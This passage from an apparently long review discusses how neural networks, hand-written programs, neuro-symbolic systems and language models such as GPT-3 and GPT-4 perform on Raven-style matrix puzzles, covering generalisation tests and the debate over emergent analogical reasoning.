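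| What training held out | Scattering Compositional Learner, familiar puzzles | Scattering Compositional Learner, held-out puzzles | Best of the 13 networks, held-out puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary I-RAVEN) | 83.0% | 83.4% | 90.9% |
| Changes in position or number | 94.7% | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| Changes in size | 94.0% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Changes in colour | 84.4% | 65.1% | 70.0% |
| Changes in shape | 95.9% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
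| Changes in colour and size | 94.2% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Changes in size and shape | 97.2% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Changes in colour and shape | 96.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Colour rules other than progression | 88.8% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Colour rules other than distribution of three | 83.4% | 63.9% | 65.7% |
| Colour rules other than arithmetic | 85.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |

These scores may be much higher than the near-chance results on PGM largely because a network can rule out many of I-RAVEN's answer options with a partial solution. When each panel has a single shape, a network that solves everything except colour has at most two options left, so it can guess correctly at least half the time. A score of 65% on held-out colour is therefore possible without applying any rule to colour. With two held-out attributes, solving the rest and guessing would give between 25% and 50%, and the best networks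 scored between 32% and 41%.

Another reason the score for position overstates how well the networks generalize is that position can change in only three of the seven layouts. Holding it out makes no difference in the other four, where the networks did almost perfectly. They did worse on the three where it can change.

A-I-RAVEN weakens the explanation that a network may fail because it learned to ignore the held-out attribute. Even when colour stays constant along the row in the training puzzles, an option with the wrong colour is incorrect, so the networks had to detect colour to reject such options. They still lost accuracy when colour changed along the row in the test puzzles.

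Some networks' low absolute scores on A-I-RAVEN could be partly due to poor training. Małkiński and Mańdziuk used one training procedure for all the networks, without tuning it for each, and several did far worse on ordinary I-RAVEN than their designers had reported. One of them, STSN, scored 59.0% instead of 95.7%. Poor training does not explain the drops in the table, because the same trained networks did well on the familiar puzzles.

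### Adding a new part to the puzzle

Małkiński and Mańdziuk's second dataset, I-RAVEN-Mesh, tests whether earlier training helps a network learn new matrices faster. It lays a pattern of 1 to 12 straight lines over I-RAVEN matrices, and the number or position of the lines follows its own rule. For example, the panels in a row might have two, four and six lines. At least one wrong option differs from the right answer only in its lines, so a solver cannot reliably succeed by ignoring them.

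Some networks trained on the new puzzles from scratch, and others trained on I-RAVEN first. The table shows their scores after training on 1/64 of the new training set, about 656 puzzles.

| Network | From scratch | After training on I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| DRNet | 26.1% | 76.7% |
| Scattering Compositional Learner | 38.8% | 73.6% |
| RelBase | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| MRNet | 51.1% | 39.0% |

Earlier training helped DRNet a great deal but made MRNet worse, and MRNet did not recover even with the full training set. Some of DRNet's advantage must come from the shapes under the lines, which follow the same rules as in the earlier training.

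### Leaving out a whole relation

PGM and A-I-RAVEN mostly test familiar relations in new places. Li (2025), in *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, instead removed entire relations from I-RAVEN's training puzzles. In one experiment, Li removed every puzzle with a progression in any attribute. In the other, Li also removed every puzzle with an arithmetic rule.

Li compared CoPINet, the Dual-Contrast Network (another image network that contrasts the answer options) and a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The transformer started from random weights, so it had none of a language model's general knowledge. It received the puzzles as lists of numbers for each object's shape, size, colour and angle, and had to write out the missing panel in the same form.

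| Network | Progression removed: familiar rules | Progression removed: omitted rule | Progression and arithmetic removed: familiar rules | Progression and arithmetic removed: omitted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, puzzles as text | 92.6% | 47.0% | 93.4% | 31.5% |
| Dual-Contrast Network | 56.9% | 36.4% | 77.4% | 23.9% |
| CoPINet | 58.5% | 30.3% | 72.8% | 16.1% |

The two image networks did better on familiar rules when Li removed two relations from training instead of one. Li attributes this to fewer rules being easier to learn.

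The transformer received the value of every attribute as text, so it did not have to recognise shapes or judge shades of grey. Its accuracy still fell by half or more, so poor perception cannot be the only reason networks fail on unfamiliar rules.

When progression was missing from its training, the transformer wrote 96.9% of individual symbols correctly on puzzles with a single central shape, but it chose the right option only 45.3% of the time. Li notes that options often differ by only one or two symbols, so a single mistake can lead to the wrong choice. The symbol score is also inflated because half the numbers in each description give the shape's location, which is always the centre in this layout.

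### Why some representations carry over

Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) asked in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* why networks succeed on some unseen rules and fail on others. They argued that even PGM's held-out triples can appear alongside familiar rules, which a network could use to find the answer. Their test, SimplifiedRPM, has one rule per row. The solver receives a sample row of three panels and must decide which of two other rows follows the same rule, so chance is 50%.

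There are 40 rules, made by applying ten relations (such as "constant", "increase by one" and XOR) to four attributes. In each experiment the researchers held out five rules, each with a different relation, and trained a network to name the rules of 350,000 rows covering the other 35. A network tested on "constant shape" had therefore trained on "constant size", "constant shade" and "constant number".

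The naming step cannot identify a rule that had no name in training, so the test used the list of numbers that the network computes just before that step. Each list represents a point in a high-dimensional space, and the network chooses the row whose point is closer to the sample's.

All the rows that follow one rule form a cloud of points, which Shang and colleagues call a rule manifold. If the clouds for two rules are far apart and compact, a row will nearly always lie closer to another row from its own cloud. Their theory, adapted from earlier work on recognising objects, expresses this as a signal-to-noise ratio. For a sample that follows rule *a* and a wrong choice that follows rule *b*, the main terms are:

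$$\mathrm{SNR}_a = \frac{\lVert \Delta x_0 \rVert^2 + R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1}{\sqrt{1/D_a + \lVert \Delta x_0 \cdot U_a \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta x_0 \cdot U_b \rVert^2}}$$

The first term in the numerator is the "signal", the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds relative to the spread of cloud *a*. The rest of the numerator corrects for a difference in size between the clouds, whose typical radii are $R_a$ and $R_b$. In the denominator, $D_a$ is the number of directions in which cloud *a* varies substantially. A larger $D_a$ helps because random differences in many directions tend to average out. The last two terms, in which $U_a$ and $U_b$ describe the directions of spread, are large when the clouds stretch towards each other.

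The predicted error rate is the area under the standard bell curve beyond the SNR. An SNR of 0 gives an error rate of 50%, the same as guessing, while an SNR of 1 gives 16% and an SNR of 2 gives about 2%. These predictions closely matched the measured errors of all four networks in the study (a ResNet, a vision transformer, the Wild Relation Network and the Scattering Compositional Learner). However, calculating the SNR requires examples of the held-out rules, so the theory explains a network's errors but can't predict them from the training rules alone.

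All four networks beat chance on unseen rules, and the Scattering Compositional Learner did best. Training had moved the clouds apart even for the rules it left out. Shang and colleagues think this happens because the network squeezes every row, including rows with unseen rules, into the directions it uses to tell the 35 trained rules apart. They call this a general mechanism, but the correlation between this squeezing and the signal averaged 0.90 for the Scattering Compositional Learner and only 0.01 for the ResNet.

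They also tested 25 people recruited online, who first did three practice trials with explanations. On a sample of 13 pairs of rules, the error rate was 27.0% for people and 26.8% for the Scattering Compositional Learner. The network also tended to fail on the pairs that people found difficult. This is the best evidence so far that a trained network can apply relations to new attributes about as well as people do. But a solver that detected only that shape follows some rule, without identifying which, could often choose correctly between two rows. The network had also trained on each relation thousands of times with other attributes, whereas the people had only everyday experience, which Shang and colleagues compare to pretraining.

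Finally, they used the theory to design a new loss function, the SNR loss. Ordinary training rewards a network for naming the right rule. The SNR loss instead rewards it for keeping the clouds of different rules easy to tell apart:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SNR}} = \sum_{(a,b)} e^{-\mathrm{SNR}_a}$$

The sum runs over pairs of training rules. A pair with an SNR of 0 adds 1 to the loss and a pair with an SNR of 3 adds only 0.05, so training concentrates on pairs that the network still confuses.

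With this loss, the Scattering Compositional Learner made 16.2% errors on held-out rules. That was better than the 22.7% it made with prototypical loss, an existing method that pulls examples of each class towards a common centre. But it was not significantly different from the result of ordinary training, so the new loss produced no clear gain in accuracy. (The 26.8% in the comparison with people comes from a different selection of rules, so the two figures do not show an improvement.)

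### Surface statistics, or rules tied to attributes?

The results on new values support the first reading most strongly. Jahrens and Martinetz's network scored 98.0% in the neutral regime but 57.8% when sizes and shades fell between those in training. A solver that had learned what "bigger" means should do almost as well on the new values. However, the Slot Abstractor did equally well in both regimes, so not all trained networks have this weakness.

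Results on new combinations of rules favour the second reading. With rule naming, the Scattering Compositional Learner's accuracy fell only from 88.7% to 76.6% when pairs of triples were new, and from 88.6% to 79.6% when pairs of attributes were new. It could hardly have reached these scores by memorising what whole puzzles look like.

In SimplifiedRPM, all four networks identified the arithmetic rules they had trained on more accurately than the logical ones. But when the attribute was new, three of the four, all except the Scattering Compositional Learner, had more trouble recognising arithmetic relations than logical ones. Weak learning cannot explain this, because they had learned addition well for the attributes they trained on. They more likely learned "add the numbers" and "add the sizes" as largely separate rules.

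The second reading therefore fits the better networks, if "tied to particular attributes" also covers being tied to a range of values. These networks learned more than surface statistics, but when they had mastered a relation for one attribute, they could seldom apply it fully to another.

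## Can built-in structure take the place of training examples?

A program that stores "increase by one" separately from any attribute can apply it to number, size and colour, whereas the trained networks mostly had to learn the rule again for each attribute. Researchers wrote programs with such general rules decades before PGM existed, and some of these programs solved real Raven problems without practising on any matrices. Later designs build in part of the structure and use a network to learn the rest.

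### Hand-written rules: FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN

Carpenter and colleagues modelled their two 1990 programs on the students whose eye movements they had tracked. They designed FAIRAVEN to perform like the median student and BETTERAVEN like the best. Both programs consist of if-then instructions (121 in FAIRAVEN), and both take symbols as input rather than pictures. To produce the symbols, the researchers had a separate group of people describe each panel in words, without trying to solve the problem, and then translated the most common descriptions.

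FAIRAVEN solves a matrix in five steps:

1. It pairs up the figures in neighbouring panels. Figures with the same name go together, and so do any two figures left over.
2. It compares each pair and records what changes. For a row with one, two and three circles, it records "one more" twice.
3. It looks for a rule that fits these changes, in this case "add one". Its list contains constant, progression, distribution of three values, and figure addition or subtraction.
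4. It does the same for the second row, then restates the rules in a form that covers both rows.
5. It applies the rules to the third row, builds a description of the missing panel, and picks the option that fits it best.

FAIRAVEN solved 23 of 34 problems, the same as the median of the 12 students. The laboratory's screen could clearly display only these 34 problems from the Advanced version, so published norms for the full test don't apply to this score. Carpenter and colleagues note that their median student performed well compared with the general population.

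BETTERAVEN can also use the "distribution of two values" rule, which requires pairing a figure with nothing when it is missing from the next panel. A "goal monitor" makes the program work on one rule at a time and back up when a guess fails. BETTERAVEN solved 32 problems, as many as the best student. It failed nine more without the new rule, and 11 more when the researchers changed it so that it started losing track of its goals after three rules.

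BETTERAVEN had no training puzzles, but its designers, Carpenter and colleagues, had worked out five types of rule by analysing the test it would be given. The two problems it could not solve were the two that did not fit those types.

### Comparing drawings: Lovett and Forbus

The model in *Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning* (Lovett and Forbus, 2017) relies less on a list of rules. It starts from line drawings in which the shapes are already separate objects. A program called CogSketch describes each panel by its shapes and their spatial relations, such as "a circle inside a square". A second program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, lines up two descriptions so that as many relations as possible correspond, which shows what the panels share and how they differ.

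The model describes how the panels differ along each row, then compares the top row's description with the middle row's. It uses what the two descriptions have in common as the rule. If two panels don't line up well, the model describes them differently, for example by splitting a shape into its edges, and tries again.

The model solved 56 of the 60 problems in the Standard version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, which put it at about the 75th percentile for American adults. Problems that were hard for the model also tended to be hard for people. This is the clearest case of a program reaching an average adult's score on the real test with no training puzzles.

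The designers still supplied the vocabulary of shapes and relations, the comparison method and the overall strategy. Barrett and colleagues similarly note that cognitive models of the test typically skip raw perception and use hand-written strategies.

### Learning to see, with the rules supplied

Neuro-symbolic systems use a neural network for perception and explicit rules for reasoning. In *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022) built one in which both parts work with vectors (long lists of numbers).

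The perception part is a ResNet that turns each panel into 512 numbers. Before training, the program gives every attribute value, such as "triangle" or "grey", its own random code of 512 numbers, each either +1 or -1. It multiplies the codes for an object's shape, size, colour and position to get a code for the whole object, and adds the codes of several objects to describe a panel. Multiplying keeps each object's attributes together. If the program simply added the codes for "red", "square", "blue" and "triangle", a red square with a blue triangle would get the same total as a blue square with a red triangle.

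The network learns to produce a vector that resembles the correct code for the panel. The program compares this vector with the codes of all 6,600 possible objects and calculates a probability for each attribute value.

The reasoning part has nothing to train. It uses a second kind of code, with 1,024 positions divided into four blocks of 256, and marks one position in each block. An operation called binding adds the marked positions of two codes, starting again from 0 after 255, much as a clock starts again after 12. The code for the number 1 is a random vector $e$, the code for 2 is $e$ bound with itself, and so on. Binding therefore adds numbers:

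$$e^{a} \odot e^{b} = e^{a+b}$$

Suppose that $e$ has position 70 marked in its first block. The codes for the first five numbers would then be:

| Number of shapes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked position | 70 | 140 | 210 | 24 | 94 |

The program can now test the tempting wrong rule for the grey matrix, "first plus second equals third". In the top row, 70 + 140 = 210, which is the code for 3 and matches the right-hand panel. In the middle row, 140 + 210 = 350, which wraps around to 94, the code for 5. But that row's right-hand panel has four shapes, so the codes don't match. The score for the addition rule is

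$$u_{\text{add}} = \mathrm{sim}(a_{11} \odot a_{12},\ a_{13}) \times \mathrm{sim}(a_{21} \odot a_{22},\ a_{23}) \times h$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the code for the number of shapes in row $i$ and column $j$, "sim" measures how similar two codes are, and $h$ is an extra check on whether the rule can apply. One row gives a similarity of 1 and the other gives 0, so the rule scores 0. When the network is unsure what a panel contains, the program uses a weighted mixture of codes, and the similarities fall somewhere in between.

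Distribution of three values works differently, because shapes have no natural order and their codes are unrelated. Suppose the codes for squares, circles and triangles have positions 10, 50 and 200 marked. Binding all three in any order gives 260, which wraps around to 4. The program detects the rule because the top two rows give the same result, and so do the first two columns. To find the missing shape, it subtracts the positions for the bottom row's triangles and squares from that result. This gives 4 − 200 − 10 = −206, which wraps around to 50, the position for circles.

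The program generates a panel by applying the most probable rule for each attribute, then picks the option closest to that panel. Because it generates an answer before comparing it with the options, it cannot use the counting shortcut in RAVEN.

### What the rules saved

Hersche and colleagues compared their system with PrAE, an earlier neuro-symbolic solver, and with the Scattering Compositional Learner, which has to learn its rules.

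| System | Are the rules supplied? | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrAE | Yes | 60.3% | 71.1% |
| Scattering Compositional Learner, retrained by Hersche and colleagues | No | 87.2% | 84.3% |
| Neuro-vector-symbolic system | Yes | 87.7% | 88.1% |
| Neuro-vector-symbolic system, with attribute labels for training | Yes | 98.5% | 99.0% |

Supplying the rules brought only a small gain over the Scattering Compositional Learner, for which Wu and colleagues had reported 95.0% accuracy on I-RAVEN. Hersche and colleagues still had to train a separate system for each of RAVEN's seven layouts, with 6,000 puzzles per layout. The training data included the right answers and the name of the rule for each attribute, and the ResNet had already been trained on a large collection of photographs.

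Most of this training was for perception. When Hersche and colleagues gave the reasoning part the correct attributes, it solved 96.9% to 99.6% of the puzzles in three layouts with several shapes, without any training. In the full system, only the perception part had adjustable weights.

Attribute labels made perception easier to learn. A network trained on 6,000 puzzles from all seven layouts, with every object labelled, identified the attributes in 97.2% of panels without a mistake. Training on 42,000 puzzles raised this to 99.8%. But each puzzle has 16 panels, so even the smaller set provided 96,000 labelled panels.

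The learned perception also generalised poorly to new combinations of attributes. Hersche and colleagues left certain combinations of two attributes out of training, such as particular shapes in particular colours, and tested the network on them. It scored 0% for all six pairs of attributes, because the design gives every combination its own unrelated code and the network had never learned to produce the new ones. A revised code that keeps the attributes separate raised the score to 72% for new combinations of colour and shape, but the score stayed at 0% for two other pairs. With the original code, a network trained on panels with one or two shapes in a 2×2 layout did correctly read 97% of panels with three or four.

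The vector arithmetic did save a lot of computation. In the 3×3 layout, shapes can occupy the nine places in 511 ways, which gives more than 260 million versions of the distribution-of-three rule for position alone. A full search took 10.7 days to solve 2,000 puzzles, while the vector method took about an hour with nearly the same accuracy.

A later system called ARLC learns the rules too. *Towards Learning to Reason* (Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues) describes how it starts with the binding operations and learns which panels to combine, and how, to predict the missing one. Given the correct attribute values instead of pictures, ARLC was almost perfect on I-RAVEN puzzles with a single central shape. It also stayed accurate, without retraining, when the researchers extended the range of values from 10 to as many as 1,000. Ordinary networks did badly on PGM's much milder test of extrapolation,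 but ARLC can construct the code for a large number the same way as for a small one.

### Passing on only comparisons

A designer can also let the network learn the rules but restrict the information it learns them from. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2024) describes networks whose later stages receive only comparisons between objects, with no direct information about the objects.

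The shapes in the grey matrix show why this could help. The table compares each panel in the top row with each panel in the middle row, with 1 for the same shape and 0 for different shapes.

| | Middle row: circles | Middle row: triangles | Middle row: squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row: squares** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Top row: circles** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Top row: triangles** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row and column of the table contains exactly one 1, which is the pattern of comparisons that distribution of three values produces. The table would be identical if stars, hearts and arrows replaced the squares, circles and triangles. A network that receives only the table has therefore, in effect, already trained on the new puzzle, even if none of its training examples contained a star. If it received the shapes themselves, it would need many examples to learn that their identity doesn't matter.

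*Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2021) introduced an early example, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). One part of the network turns each image into an embedding and stores it in a memory, next to a label that a second part produces. When another image arrives, the memory returns the labels of the stored images that resemble it. The second part never receives the embeddings, so it has to solve the task from these labels.

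Webb and colleagues tested ESBN on simple tasks, including distribution of three values, with a set of 100 characters. In the hardest version of that task, the training problems used only five of the characters and the test problems used the other 95. ESBN was still almost perfect, while standard networks did much worse. ESBN did need training on the rule, but only with five characters.

Each image in these tasks contained a single character, but a matrix panel can contain several shapes, which a network has to separate before it can compare them. OCRA, which Webb, Mondal and Cohen presented in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction* (2023), first divides an image into "slots", ideally one per object, and then compares the slots in pairs. The Slot Abstractor uses the same approach but can handle more objects and relations.

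On PGM, the Slot Abstractor handled new values better than earlier networks, but it still needed the full training set and stayed close to chance on rules about shape colour if shape colour had not followed a rule in training. Comparisons cannot help with a feature that the network has learned to ignore. A same-or-different comparison cannot distinguish 1, 2, 3 from 1, 3, 2, so learning a progression also requires a measure of how much two panels differ and in which direction.

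### Two routes without labelled answers

Zhuo and Kankanhalli (2020), in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Neural Networks*, built in a different kind of knowledge, the fact that the two complete rows of a matrix must obey its rule. Their method needs no answer key. It labels the two complete rows as correct and all eight possible versions of the third row as incorrect, although one of those eight is right. They hoped the right version would resemble the complete rows so closely that the network would score it above the other seven.

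*Analogical and Relational Reasoning with Spiking Neural Networks* (Omari, McKay and Gedeon, 2020) reports RAVEN scores of 28.5% and 20.6% for two versions of its network. Both beat chance, but a program that used only RAVEN's counting shortcut would do far better. The network also still trained on thousands of matrices, although without being given the answers.

Omari and colleagues reported 71.0% and 93.2% for their own "unsupervised" networks. However, these networks received features from a ResNet instead of the pictures themselves, and the researchers had apparently trained that ResNet on the right answers. The scores therefore do not show what a network can learn without those answers.

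*Zero-shot Visual Reasoning through Probabilistic Analogical Mapping* (Webb, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes visiPAM, a model that is not trained on its task, although that task is not a matrix problem. The model is given pictures of two objects and has to match their corresponding parts, such as a cat's head and legs with a horse's. A pretrained vision network supplies an embedding for each part, and visiPAM adds the spatial relations between parts. It then searches for the matching that makes both the parts and their relations as similar as possible.

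visiPAM was not trained on such matching problems, but it did better than a leading network that was. On a second task, matching three-dimensional objects from different categories, its pattern of answers was close to people's.

Finding correspondences is only one step in solving a matrix, but often a difficult one. Carpenter and colleagues examined problems where it was unclear or misleading which figures belonged together. In 74% of the errors on these problems, the students' comments showed that they had paired the wrong figures or could not decide which to pair. visiPAM can do this step for everyday objects by combining general visual learning with a built-in method of comparison, but it does not infer a rule from a row of panels or generate a missing panel.

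### Has the designer already done the induction?

Carpenter and colleagues raised the main objection to their own programs, FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN. The programs are given a list of possible rules and only have to recognise which ones apply, while a person taking the test gets no list. Yang and Kunda call the first process rule matching and the second rule induction, and they say that neuro-symbolic systems are, in a sense, a special case of rule matching. If the test is meant to measure how well someone finds rules, a designer who supplies the rules has already solved much of the problem.

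Carpenter and colleagues reply that the students seemed to know most of the rules already. Every student correctly described each type of rule, except distribution of two values, on at least some problems. The students differed mainly in whether they could pick out a familiar rule when several applied at once.

Research on infants supports a broader version of this reply. Spelke and Kinzler argue in *Core Knowledge* (2007) that people are born with basic systems for representing objects, actions, number and space. Others emphasize early learning more, and Fox and Mitchum's work suggests that schooling and modern life teach people further habits of abstraction. On either view, adults bring much structure to their first matrix, so it seems unfair to demand that a machine start with none.

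The reply does not hold for the exception, problems that involve distribution of two values. The students' average error rates on these problems ranged from 42% to 59%, so they solved roughly half of them, although nobody had told them the rule. FAIRAVEN, which did not have the rule, solved none of them, and BETTERAVEN also failed them when the researchers removed the rule. People can evidently find a rule they did not already know, or at least assemble one from simpler ideas.

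Yang and Kunda point out that there is no sharp distinction between matching and induction. A program with a few specific rules is matching, but one that can generate a vast number of rules from a small set of building blocks is doing something closer to induction. They also defend short lists of rules, arguing that a few rules can cover a very wide range of problems if the program's way of describing the figures is powerful enough.

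A method that works without a list may still fail to capture an abstract rule. Hersche and colleagues used their panel codes to solve 6,000 simple analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" Binding the codes for A and B captured the relation from a single example, and binding the result with C gave the right answer every time. But the captured relation was a specific swap, such as a square for a pentagon and size 2 for size 5. The researchers had built the analogies so that C always matched A in the attributes that changed. If C had been a triangle instead of a square, the result would not have matched the code for any object.

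The argument that people also start with prior knowledge therefore justifies some kinds of built-in structure better than others. It supports giving a machine objects, numbers and a way to compare things, as Lovett and Forbus did, because people have these long before they see a matrix problem. It gives much less support to building in a list of rules that researchers drew up by studying the test.

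## Can language models solve matrices written as text without training on them?

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a collection of more than 400 billion tokens, mostly from the web. OpenAI did not design it for matrices or similar puzzles, unlike the researchers who built rules or comparisons into their solvers. GPT-3 could not take images as input, so testing it on matrices required writing them as text.

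### How a matrix becomes text

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a format in which each panel is a pair of square brackets with one digit per attribute. For the grey matrix, let the first digit be the number of shapes, the second their type (7 for squares, 9 for circles, 8 for triangles) and the third their colour (6 for grey). The puzzle is then:

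```
[1 7 6] [2 9 6] [3 8 6]
[2 9 6] [3 8 6] [4 7 6]
[3 8 6] [4 7 6] [
```

The text breaks off after an opening bracket. A model that continues with "5 9 6]" has answered "five grey circles".

Someone looking at the picture has to separate, count and recognise the shapes. They also have to decide which attributes matter, since the size, tilt and arrangement of the shapes might follow rules too. In the text version, all of this is already done. Each attribute also has a fixed place, so the solver knows what to compare with what. The students Carpenter and colleagues tested often went wrong in working out what to compare.

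Digits can also make a rule easier to find. A solver trained on a lot of text can continue "3, 4" with "5" without using the upper rows, although it still needs those rows to find the circles.

Researchers disagree about how much of the test is preserved when the pictures are converted to text. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) says the text version "arguably" keeps the relational demands of the original. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses both formats and treats them as measures of the same ability. Merlo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbird Language Matrices*, object that transcribing a picture may give away part of the solution. They are right, but a text matrix can still test whether a solver finds the rules once it has the attributes.

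### GPT-3 and the digit matrices

Webb and colleagues wrote a program to generate new puzzles, called digit matrices, instead of transcribing existing ones. The rules are like those of Raven's Standard version. Some problems use one to three constant, progression or distribution-of-three rules. Others use a single logical rule (OR, AND or XOR).

The human results come from 40 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and exclude three others who got nearly everything wrong. Each student received instructions, one easy example and 32 problems, one of each subtype. For each problem, students wrote an answer and then chose from eight options. A late-2022 version of GPT-3 received 40 problems of each subtype, with no instructions or examples.

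For the multiple-choice test, the researchers added each option to the matrix in turn and calculated how probable GPT-3 found it:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid \text{matrix}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens of option $k$, and $p$ is the probability GPT-3 assigns to each token given all the text before it. The option with the highest $s_k$ counted as GPT-3's choice. GPT-3 received each of the eight options separately, so unlike CoPINet on RAVEN, it could not compare them.

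GPT-3 did better than the average student on every major type of problem, though the best student solved every problem. When both had to write the answer, GPT-3's odds of being right were 1.88 times the students' odds. If students solved 60% of a certain kind of problem, for example, GPT-3 would solve about 74%. When both chose from a set of options, the ratio was 6.27.

The same features made problems harder for both GPT-3 and people, but affected GPT-3 much more. In this table, a ratio below 1 means the feature lowered the odds of a correct answer.

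| Feature of the problem | Students | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| A two-rule problem includes a progression | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| A three-rule problem has one more distinct rule | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| The digits in a logic problem are out of line with each other | 0.52 | 0.06 |

A ratio of 0.07 would reduce a success rate from 95% to 57%. Webb and colleagues count these effects as signs of a human-like process. They also report that GPT-3's accuracy across the 32 subtypes correlated with the students', but the correlation was only 0.39, so differences in the students' accuracy accounted for about 15% of the variation in GPT-3's.

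Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, meaning that the ability arose from general training on text. They did not claim that the model reasons as people do, and suggested that it might solve a problem as a whole where people would break it into parts. It had also needed far more training text than any person reads.

Their experiment was zero-shot in the usual sense, so it shows that a general model could find several of Raven's rules on the first attempt if someone else supplied the attributes. It is less certain that the test was as hard as Raven's. Webb and colleagues point out that people made about as many errors on digit matrices as on picture matrices, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disputed that the two are essentially equal in difficulty. Similar error rates in people also don't show that the two would be equally hard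 for a machine.

### RAVEN as text

In 2023, Xiaoyang Hu, Shane Storks and colleagues tested an earlier version of GPT-3 on I-RAVEN, which, unlike the digit matrices, includes addition and subtraction rules. They also wrote the attributes as numbers and used the model's probabilities to pick an answer. Hersche and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored 78.0% on the 2×2 layout and 86.4% on the 3×3 layout. For the layout with a single central shape, they give 77.2% in one place and 86.4% in another.

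GPT-3 kept its high accuracy on the 2×2 and 3×3 layouts when the prompt contained only the bottom row. Hersche and colleagues conclude that those layouts require no analogical reasoning, because a solver can do well without comparing rows. They tested only on the single-shape layout.

How the attributes are written may also matter a lot. Hersche and colleagues write that numbers have worked better than verbal descriptions, and cite an earlier test in which OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 18%.

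### Shuffled alphabets

The main dispute over Webb and colleagues' conclusion began with letter-string analogies, a different task from the same study. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what does "i j k l" become? Most people answer "i j k m". GPT-3 had beaten the students on these problems too.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that "zero-shot" implies the model has never seen the problems or variants of them. Websites discuss letter-string problems, and Webb and colleagues had acknowledged that GPT-3 might have trained on some of them. Hodel and West also argued that a test designed for people may not measure the same ability in a language model.

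They therefore put the alphabet in a random order, which they listed in the prompt, and used steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 scored below 10% on most types of problem that required a new letter. It did well only at removing a repeated letter and sorting letters, where all the letters of the answer are already in the question. The 121 students who took the same test did about as well as on the ordinary alphabet.

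Changes like these create what *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls counterfactual tasks, such as doing arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. A solver should do about as well on the altered task as on the original unless its method depends on the usual conditions. Hodel and West's results suggest that GPT-3's success with letter strings depended on the familiar alphabet. These results are not direct evidence about digit matrices, which Webb and colleagues had invented for their study.

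### Moved blanks and new symbols

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested altered versions of both tasks. In the letter-string problems, they moved 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3 and 45.2% for GPT-4. People's accuracy stayed fairly steady as the alphabet became less familiar, while the models' accuracy fell. On the hardest problems, people and models both did badly, with 26.0% for people and 19.5% for GPT-4.

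For the digit matrices, Lewis and Mitchell made one set in which the missing panel could be anywhere in the grid, and another in which symbols replaced the digits. They left progressions out of the symbol set because the symbols have no order. About 300 people took part, each solving ten problems of one kind. GPT-3 was no longer available, so they used the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both the people and the models had to write their answers.

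| Solver | Original digit matrices | Blank in a random position | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

The symbol results support Webb and colleagues. If the models had relied on familiar strings of digits, strange symbols should have lowered their scores substantially, but the scores fell by only about two points.

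The models did worse when the blank was moved, which is a more serious problem for the claim that they reason in a general way. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple matrix, so it had not misread the format. GPT-3.5 located it in six. A person who has found the rule can use it to fill any gap, but the models did much better when the answer was the next thing in the text, which is what they were trained to predict.

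But the test was stricter for the models than for the people. Lewis and Mitchell told the models to give only the answer, as briefly as possible, so the models could not write out any steps, while people could think for as long as they liked. They chose simple prompts because Webb and colleagues had used them, and left step-by-step prompts and reasoning models to future work. Their results show that GPT-4's immediate answers were fragile, but not that GPT-4 would have failed if it had been allowed to write out its steps.

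### Was the difficulty counting?

Webb and colleagues had already replied to the letter-string criticisms in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024). They argued that problems with a shuffled alphabet require counting positions in a list, which language models were known to do badly. A model might therefore work out the analogy but miscount the letters.

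In one of their problems, for example, the shuffled alphabet begins "x y l k w b f z t" and later contains the run "q a h v g m". If "q a h v" becomes "q a h m", what does "k w b f" become? The answer is "k w b t", because m is two places after v in this alphabet, and t is two places after f.

They gave these problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without any hint to do so, it usually wrote code to look up the position of each letter. For the example, the code returned 12, 13, 14 and 15 (counting from 0) for "q a h v" and 17 for m. GPT-4 worked out that the last letter's position had gone up by two, then applied the same change to "k w b f".

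With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems with one-letter steps and 30 of 60 with two-letter steps. The difference between its performance and people's was not statistically significant. GPT-4 did about equally well with a newly shuffled alphabet, so it had probably not memorised the published problems.

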